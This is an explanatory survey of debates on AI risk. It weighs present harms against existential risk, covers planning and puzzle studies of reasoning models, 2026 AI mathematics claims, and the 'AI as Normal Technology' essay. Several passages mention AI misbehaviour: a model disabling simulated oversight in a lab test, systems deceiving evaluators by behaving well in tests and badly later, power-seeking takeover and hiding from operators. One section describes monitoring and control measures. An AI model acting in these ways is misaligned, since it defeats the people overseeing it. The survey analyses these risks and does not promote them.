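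People harmed by earlier AI systems are still owed repair when AI becomes more capable. The contrast between present and future people weakens, though, as the expected date of very powerful AI gets closer. The critique of longtermism also predates the AI boom, since Torres published an essay against it in the magazine *Aeon* in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Gebru and Torres draw on this critique to argue that developers should build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety protocols, and give up on building a machine that is supposed to know everything. Many people who worry about human extinction would gladly accept that advice.

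### Where effort achieves more

Swoboda and colleagues report that in June 2023 Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch urged people to concentrate on already familiar problems, including misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy. One reason to agree with her is that people can measure a known harm, try a remedy and measure again. This can increase the share of the problem that extra effort removes, which is the last factor in the priority rule.

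Work on present harms can have measurable results, as an audit of face-analysis software showed. Buolamwini and Gebru found that three companies' products misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, those three error rates had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, still got 31% and 23% wrong. A couple of researchers with a set of photographs had found a fault and prompted companies to fix much of it. Nobody can audit extinction risk this way, because if a laboratory's work cut the risk from 5% to 4%, no one could observe the difference.

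The obvious weakness of this argument is that a harm can be well understood and still be hard to reduce. Police know a great deal about fraud, yet it remains common. A poorly understood problem can also be worth studying, because the first researchers to work on it may learn a lot with few resources. With extinction at stake, even a small chance of learning something useful could be worth more than a reliable improvement in software.

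A stronger version of the argument avoids the comparison by claiming that ordinary work reduces both kinds of risk. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Argument from Human Frailty. In their reconstruction, AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, malice or careless regulation. Correcting those failings would reduce existential risk too and is worth doing anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. They trace the idea to comments by several researchers, including Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, who spoke in 2023 of the "natural stupidity of believing the hype".

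Swoboda and colleagues accept that better design and regulation would prevent many serious accidents, but they find two problems with the conclusion. First, people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Second, if every disaster involving a machine counts as a human failing because somebody built or approved the machine, then "correct human failings" is true but gives no guidance. They add that humanity might get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. By contrast, the makers of software that discriminates against job applicants can correct it after the first complaint.

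Capability gains weaken this argument. When models could not plan, researchers had to reason about loss of control from first principles. Now, when a model disables simulated oversight in a laboratory test, they can change its training and run the test again. Previously, only present harms allowed this kind of feedback. New models also bring new kinds of present harm that nobody has measured yet.

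### Power in few hands

Some critics expect the main danger to come from AI that works as its owners intend. Companies and states can use it to watch, replace or manipulate people, and the better it works, the more power its owners have over everyone else.

More capable AI makes surveillance more powerful. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Even a police state that recorded every telephone call would have needed people to listen to them. The policy analyst Dean Ball told Persuasion in a 2026 interview that the US government cannot directly collect citizens' private data without a warrant, except in extraordinary circumstances. Agencies can, though, buy location records and similar data from commercial brokers. Until recently, a shortage of analysts limited what they could do with this data, but a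 model that reads and cross-references all of it removes that limit.

Democracies may not be immune. Kasirzadeh cites the hacking of Greek opposition politicians' phones and the Polish government's use of Pegasus spyware against civil society. She describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken. Neither case needed advanced AI, so they are evidence about what governments will do with surveillance tools, and only indirectly about AI.

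This argument also predates the debate about extinction that ChatGPT set off. Shoshana Zuboff made a version of it about technology companies in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* in 2019, and the Stochastic Parrots authors criticized the concentration of power in their reply to the pause letter in March 2023.

This is a good argument for worrying about AI, but it is not clear that it supports putting present harms first. If one company or state could use AI to rule permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even with people rather than machines in charge. The argument also assumes that the owners stay in control of their systems. But the abilities that would let a company dominate a country, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, are the same ones Carlsmith listed in describing systems that might seize power for themselves.

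A critic can reply that the remedies differ, which matters to legislators. Competition law, privacy law and limits on police use of AI would help against concentrated power however the technology develops. Measures against loss of control might concentrate power further, for instance if a government licensed only two or three laboratories to build the strongest models and kept the details secret. This is a serious objection, and supporters of such measures should have an answer to it. But it concerns how to reduce existential risk, and someone who thinks that risk is high could accept it entirely. Capability gains strengthen this reason for putting present harms first more clearly than they strengthen any other.

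### The arithmetic of the long term

Thorstad grants his opponents, for the sake of argument, that future people count as much as present ones and that the best action is the one with the best expected results. He then claims that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk make three mistakes, and that correcting them can lower the value by many orders of magnitude. According to Eevee and Thorstad (2023), he published the first part, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, on his blog on 27 May 2023, three days before the statement on extinction appeared. The full paper followed as a working paper in July, and the journal *Ethics* published it in 2024.

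One mistake is to treat existential risk as a single event. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation.

Thorstad points out that each century brings its own risk. To reach the end of the billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk is r in every century, the probability of that is

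(1 − r)^10,000,000.

For this probability to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The estimates he cites from people worried about existential risk are mostly between 15% and 20% for this century alone. Achieving this seemingly negligible reduction would therefore mean making the world about 100,000 times safer and keeping it that way for ten million centuries, nearly all of which are beyond the control of anyone alive today.

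If the risk stays the same in every century, cutting this century's total risk by 1% is worth one hundredth of a century of human life, or about one extra year for everyone, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. A higher risk leaves more to remove now, but survivors face the same danger in the next century and probably have a short future. Arguing that humanity is in great danger from many sources therefore weakens the case that preventing any one catastrophe has astronomical value.

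The standard reply, a view held by Ord and others, is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there, perhaps because people have settled other planets or have advanced AI to protect them. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that reducing existential risk can be very valuable even if this is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would survive its other dangers long enough to reach it. Reducing existential risk is then a hundred times less valuable than if safety were certain, but this hardly matters if the future could hold 10³⁰ people or more.

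The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion then depends on very small probabilities of very large numbers, which many people refuse to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence is. The reply also changes the case for working on AI, which now requires believing both that AI might destroy humanity and that AI, or something equally powerful, might one day make humanity almost permanently safe.

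Thorstad's own method supports a more modest reply. To compare existential risks with present problems, he corrected a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%. One of their models had put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20% per century and a benefit that lasts only for the current century, and got $35,000 to $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

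That model, however, put the risk of biological extinction at no more than about 1 in 7,000 per century. In Thorstad's formula, the years of life saved are

10¹² × 0.01 × b/r,

where 10¹² is the number of years that ten billion people live in a century, 0.01 is the 1% reduction, b is the risk in question and r is the total risk per century. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten and the total at one in six. With those figures, $250 billion spent to cut the risk from AI by 1% would cost about $42 per year of life, less than half as much as the charities. If the risk from AI is only 0.1% and Ord is right about everything else, the cost is about $1,700, and the charities win easily. The 1% reduction is an assumption, so the figures show only how much depends on the probability.

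Thorstad's correction is therefore a strong objection to the idea that any chance of extinction, however small, outweighs everything else, but a much weaker one to the view of someone who puts the chance at one in ten. Improvements in AI don't change his mathematics, but they can raise b and so raise the value of work on AI. They also make it a little easier to believe that a time of perils could end.

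### Catastrophe by accumulation

The arguments so far treat existential AI risk and present harms as separate, as have leading figures on both sides. When CNN asked Hinton in 2023 about Gebru's concerns, he called them "different" from his own and not "existentially serious". In January 2024 Kasirzadeh argued that this separation is a mistake, because AI could cause an existential catastrophe in two ways.

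The decisive kind of existential risk is sudden, as in Minsky's thought experiment about a theorem-proving machine that takes over the Earth's resources. A single source disrupts almost every part of society at once and becomes harder to stop as it gains resources.

In accumulative existential risk, many AI systems gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much. In her scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official information. Governments are too busy with their own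 crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Work against disinformation or insecure devices would then also be work against existential risk, but this does not apply to every present harm. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased hiring program may be a serious injustice without making civilization more fragile, so preventing extinction would be a poor argument for fixing it.

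The main objection to Kasirzadeh's model is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She answers that today's world is much more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. That shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from COVID-19. The example therefore doesn't show that a collapse could be permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential. Kasirzadeh concedes that much of the model still needs testing, and proposes simulations and a search for early warning signs.

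Kasirzadeh suggests central control like that over nuclear weapons for decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced AI. For accumulative risks, she suggests many separate regulators who share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She wants both approaches, and she wants research on how social harms build up to get as much attention as research on superintelligence.

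More capable AI strengthens this argument, because the scenario requires AI more capable than the systems of 2024. In it, networks of hijacked devices that can act on their own attack the power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design pathogens. A skeptic who thinks AI will stay weak therefore has reason to doubt the accumulative kind of catastrophe as well as the decisive kind. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen presented the basic idea before ChatGPT, in a 2022 paper that described existing AI as an existential risk factor.

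## 2024–2025: the claim that reasoning models do not reason

The argument that language models repeat text without understanding it was about systems trained mainly to predict text. That description no longer fitted well after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Many critics moved to the narrower claim that the long chains of steps these models write out are not genuine reasoning. They supported it with better experiments than those used for the earlier argument, and the models did badly on them at first.

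### What o1 changed

Earlier models used about the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question. o1 writes out its working before it answers, and it writes more for some questions than for others. OpenAI hides this working from users but charges them for it. The company kept the details of o1's training secret. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, guessed that OpenAI had taken a model like GPT-4o and rewarded it for chains of steps that led to good answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, and described how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check.

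This training weakened the older argument, which applied only to systems that learn from the form of language alone. Critics could now also examine the models' written steps. These steps can look like reasoning but only imitate solutions from the training data, and researchers can test for imitation by changing a problem's wording or size while keeping its logic.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, had argued that language models do "approximate retrieval", producing something close to their training data. About a week after o1-preview came out, he and his colleagues wrote that it seemed to be an approximate reasoner instead. They still had doubts about its reliability, its cost and the lack of any guarantee that its answers were right.

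### Block-stacking with disguised names

Kambhampati's group had introduced its planning test in *PlanBench* (2022). The best-known part has 600 problems with three to five blocks. A model reads the starting and target arrangements, then lists the moves for a single hand that holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. The shortest solution to each problem takes 2 to 16 steps, and software checks each answer.

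A second version uses misleading words for the same problems. Picking a block up from the table becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and a block that rests on another "craves" it. A third uses random strings of letters and digits. The logic is the same in all three, so a system that works from the rules should do equally well on each, as conventional planning software does.

Before o1, the best model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 still solved only 10% when told what each disguised word meant. This is good evidence that those models relied on familiar wording. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller study by the same group, reports that o1-preview solved 94% of a set of delivery-planning problems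 and 52% of a disguised version.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview on 110 longer problems, which had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and it solved only 23.6% of them. They gave it another 100 problems that they had made impossible to solve. It recognized this in 27 and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A free planning program solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

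Later models did much better on harder tests. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with software. They also ran three conventional planners, including two competition winners, for up to 30 minutes per task.

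| Test | System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench blocks (600 problems) | LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| | o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Competition tasks (360) | GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| | GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| | Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working shows that it often identified four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with the random names than with the original ones. It was still far behind the best conventional planner in some domains, such as planning routes for planetary rovers, and it used vastly more computing.

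Results also vary between recent models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets without help, while GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's proposed method.

### Word problems with an irrelevant clause

The second study, *GSM-Symbolic*, came from Apple in October 2024. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues suspected that some questions from GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, had ended up in models' training data. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them.

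Most models did a little worse on the new versions. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82%, o1-preview from 96% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o hardly at all. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues later objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used the wrong statistical test, and that the drops were not significant under a suitable one. Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that this follows from their critics' assumptions. With only 100 original questions, the standard error for a model that gets 95% right is about two points, so a three-point drop is weak evidence.

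Accuracy fell much more in a second experiment, in which the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but does not change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, while one small model's fell from about 81% to 18%.

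Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning may be closer to sophisticated pattern-matching than to logic. Subtracting the small kiwis can fairly be called pattern-matching, but people do it too. In 1979 French researchers told primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and most of the children answered by combining the numbers. The pupils had learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, and models trained on school problems could learn the same thing. On problems with irrelevant details, o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o, which suggests the weakness was already shrinking when Apple published the study.

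### Four puzzles and a collapse in accuracy

In June 2025 another Apple team, including several of the same researchers, published the study that got the most attention. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise step by step without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
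- Checker jumping: swap rows of red and blue checkers that can only slide or jump forward.
- River crossing: ferry pairs of actors and agents in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks world: rearrange stacks of blocks, as in PlanBench.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model with and without reasoning mode, plus OpenAI's o3-mini, taking 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better at medium sizes. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models also wrote shorter reasoning as they approached that point, although they had room to write much more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

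The Tower of Hanoi became the most disputed case. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The minimum number of moves M therefore follows the rule

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, and fifteen need 32,767.

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and said that Anthropic's Claude Opus had written most of it. Lawsen estimated that writing down one move takes about 10 tokens. The solution for 15 disks would then need roughly 330,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 the models were allowed, so no model could have listed it in full. Some answers had also stopped early, with a note that the list was cut off to keep it from getting too long. When Lawsen prompted several models for a short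 program that would print the 15-disk solution, the programs were nearly always correct, though he noted that he had run few trials.

A lack of output space can explain the failures at 15 disks but not at eight, where the collapse had already begun. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that the first wrong move typically came around move 40. When they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of the paper, the result hardly changed.

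A constant error rate per token doesn't explain the collapse either. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens in a row right with probability pᵀ. At p = 0.999, it would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks and only 8% of the time with eight, which would look like a collapse without any change in ability. But a constant error rate would put the first error at about the same move whatever the number of disks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

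Lawsen's best point was that the river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study had scored models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from the revised version, but pointed out that their models mostly collapsed at three pairs anyway, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 trials for each set-up. They split the Tower of Hanoi into stages and asked for only a few moves at a time, so the model didn't have to write a long answer. It still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

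By contrast, when tested only on river crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model had little trouble with a two-person boat, including on the three-pair puzzle that Apple's models had failed. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and Apple's river crossing result reflected the particular models it tested. The Tower of Hanoi result held up better, at least for models working without tools in 2025.

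### From puzzles to superintelligence

None of the three teams drew a conclusion about existential AI risk. Valmeekam and colleagues came closest to discussing danger when they warned that a system that confidently makes wrong plans should not be used in safety-critical settings, which is a worry about present harms. The Apple researchers wrote about "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" and called for more research.

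Newspaper commentary went further. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite a Guardian column by Gary Marcus headlined "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do" and a Wall Street Journal column by Christopher Mims headlined "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon". They also note that some critics used the study to call reasoning models mere stochastic parrots. Mims's headline is explicitly about risk, since it forecasts when a takeover might happen, but the study tested a few models on sale in early 2025.

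The argument is still better than the one from lack of understanding. To seize power, a system would have to carry out long plans in unfamiliar situations, and these experiments measured something related. But to support a forecast, the failures would also have to persist in later models and in models that can use tools.

### What "genuine reasoning" can mean

Critics used "do not reason" to mean at least three different things. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent uses logical steps to reach a novel goal, which combines several of these meanings.

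In one sense of the word, a system reasons if it follows a method that works for every case instead of recalling similar cases. Someone who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi can apply it to 8 disks as well as to 5, given enough patience. The Apple puzzles tested whether models could do this, and the models failed.

In one sense, a system reasons if its answer depends on the logic of a problem and not on its wording or irrelevant details. Researchers tested this by disguising a block-stacking task and by adding an irrelevant remark about small kiwis to an arithmetic problem. Models from 2024 did badly on these tests. By 2026, the best models lost little accuracy when researchers disguised a planning task.

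Reasoning can mean a human-like process, in which the answer comes about with comprehension, as it does in a person. Shojaee and colleagues used this meaning when they explained why they had not let the models write programs. They cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and gives perfect replies in Chinese. They also gave the example of a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands.

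Whether an AI system understands, or reasons the way humans do, matters to how dangerous it is only as a clue to what it will do next. A teacher has good reason to care how a student got an answer, but someone defending a computer network has no such reason to care how an attacker found the way in.

Lacking the right procedure matters when it limits what a system can achieve. Lawsen's 15-disk test shows that it may barely limit a model that can run code, since a short program makes all 32,767 moves correctly. The program is in many textbooks, so critics can object that the model may have remembered it. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure reasoning, but an attacker can use a remembered program as well as an invented one. Shojaee and colleagues made a better argument when they asked how a model that cannot follow steps reliably could write complex code or coordinate several tools.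 Their question implies that such a model would struggle with these tasks, but results since then have gone against that prediction.

Robustness matters most, but how much it matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily retry doesn't need a reliable system, since a method that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. A plan that allows only one attempt does need reliability, because a plan with 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only about 36% of the time. Models' unreliability is therefore some protection against a takeover that would have to stay hidden from start to finish, and much less protection against break-ins and fraud. Unreliable models are also a present harm when a hospital or a court relies on them.

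### Research mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest test of the novelty in Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition, because a model can't have memorized a proof that didn't exist. The research group Epoch AI has a test made up of major unsolved problems, called FrontierMath: Open Problems. In 2026 it announced the second solution in that test, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

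Models settled other open questions. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. A week later, human researchers used the same technique to disprove another major conjecture, which is good evidence that the argument contained a usable idea. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said that a later OpenAI model had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

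Larger claims followed in the autumn. Most came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Lean can rule out a faulty deduction, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describe what experts had and had not confirmed about OpenAI's results. Details on the Riemann hypothesis come from Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

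| Claim | Announced | Confirmed by others | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow (OpenAI) | 8 September | A Cambridge-led team thinks the Lean code probably reflects a real solution | The written proof does not match the code |
| Kakeya conjecture true in every dimension; Exponential Time Hypothesis false (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study | Experts had only begun to work out what the results mean |
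| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the Lean code on 10 November | OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof; the second half of the problem is untouched |
| Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude) | 20 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities reportedly confirmed the code on 21 November | Alpöge does not yet understand all of the 17 million lines; the prize institute requires publication and at least two years' wait |

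Only Techno-Science, a popular science site, has reported that outside experts confirmed the Riemann proof. Until mathematicians publish their own checks, the claim is best treated as probable but unsettled. Companies also choose which results to announce, and outsiders don't know how many attempts failed.

The Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. A skeptic can therefore say that the models are recombining known methods. But most human proofs also build on earlier work, and Mirzadeh and colleagues asked only for a novel goal.

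Kambhampati's position has held up better. He and his colleagues had long recommended pairing a language model with software that checks its answers, and in their tests this raised accuracy on block-stacking problems to 82% before o1 existed. Proofs in Lean similarly show what a model can do with a checker, so they don't refute the view that a model alone is unreliable. The danger depends on what the combination can do, since nothing forces a developer or a criminal to use a model alone.

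Mathematicians have meanwhile begun to argue about their own understanding, rather than that of the models. In an October lecture reported in The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Terence Tao said that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that blindly optimizing for it now harms mathematics. In making this criticism, he assumes that the models do solve the problems.

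These results are more relevant to existential AI risk the more closely dangerous tasks resemble writing a proof. A failed proof wastes only computing time, nobody is trying to prevent the proof, and a checker can immediately verify it. Finding a software flaw is similar because an exploit either works or doesn't. Winning over a government or hiding from suspicious operators for months gives slow, ambiguous feedback, and a mistake may end the attempt. Skeptics can still doubt that models will manage such tasks, but they need evidence from tests of agents in the world.

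## 2025: AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Their argument was meant to hold up whatever new models could do, unlike skepticism based on puzzles that models fail, which has to be rechecked with each release. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, and they think people can and should keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

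In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view, which they find among both utopians and doomsayers, that AI is something like a new species, autonomous and possibly superintelligent. They call AI "normal" without implying that its effects will be minor. Their own view is a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. They present it as a worldview, attach no probabilities to it, and describe what they consider the median outcome.

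### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which discussions of "AI progress" usually lump together. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into applications. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use an application, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organizing a company. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates the distinction with legal research. The next version of a language model is an invention, a research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool en masse is diffusion.

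AI applications take longer to develop when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software handled harder roads and collected better data, but this took more than two decades because a driving error could kill someone. Much of companies' know-how is also unwritten, and they hesitate to share private data with AI developers. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

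Adoption is slow partly because of safety concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. More complex software can go wrong in ways that its makers don't notice. A tool from the medical software company Epic, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

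Institutions are slow to adapt to new technology even where nobody's life is at stake. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity brought little visible gain in productivity. The gain came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits on progress in AI methods. AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades and have relied on one design, the transformer, for most of the last ten years. This is the weakest part of the case, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument doesn't depend on it.

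### Why a better model would not refute them

"AI as Normal Technology" describes its argument that AI's effects will be slow as "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". It argues that AI does good or harm mainly when someone deploys it, so the speed of laboratory research is not directly relevant.

The normal technology view breaks with the capability premise. Marcus's prompts and Apple's puzzles counted against AI only while models failed them, but on this view the economy would change slowly even if a model passed every test. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told their new supporters that this was a bad reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would not be a reason to disagree either.

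This position is consistent, but if no new model's abilities could count against it, some other kind of evidence should be able to. "AI as Normal Technology" names the rate of adoption as a key measure to track. It also distrusts benchmarks as a measure of usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people who took the American bar exam, but the paper argues that the exam mostly rewards recall, while a lawyer's most valuable work is the hardest to grade.

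### Power, and how to limit it

In the second half of the essay, which is about danger, Narayanan and Kapoor think we should worry about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than "intelligence", which nobody can measure on one scale. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet their tools and knowledge let them alter the climate.

Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the worry about loss of control into two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems more power and powerful systems then escape control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence, they say, see no hope of preventing the first step and so rely on alignment, which means training systems to want what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from acquiring the power.

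"AI as Normal Technology" takes its methods for controlling AI largely from ordinary engineering. Auditors can test a system before and during use. Monitoring software can call in a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers can halt operations at a preset threshold, as they do on stock exchanges. The principle of least privilege gives a program only the access it needs for its task. Designers can make actions reversible and use simple, reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. The paper rejects having a person approve every decision, because either the person starts approving decisions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins. It predicts that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

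"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that the market will often punish carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety record and became the leader, while Cruise lost its license and Uber sold its unit. The paper acknowledges that social media went differently, because social harms are much harder to trace to a product than crashes are to a car.

"AI as Normal Technology" would put the main defenses against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so the paper argues that spam filters and secure browsers do more good than a model that refuses. It takes the same approach to catastrophic misalignment. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. The paper answers that nobody would give such a system important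 decisions, since a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them as fast as possible would be switched off long before it ran a factory. A system might behave well in tests and badly later. The paper calls this deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and points out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it.

The essay's argument about the economy doesn't depend on how fast research moves, but its argument about safety still assumes a limit on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much easier if they are right that AI on its own won't become much more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Of the steps a catastrophe would require, they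 mostly dispute that control will fail, and they do so partly by assuming this limit.

### Systemic harms before misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they consider. They call a risk speculative if its true probability might turn out to be zero once people know more. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but further measurements all but ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor don't class nuclear war as speculative, because no amount of observation now would settle whether it will happen.

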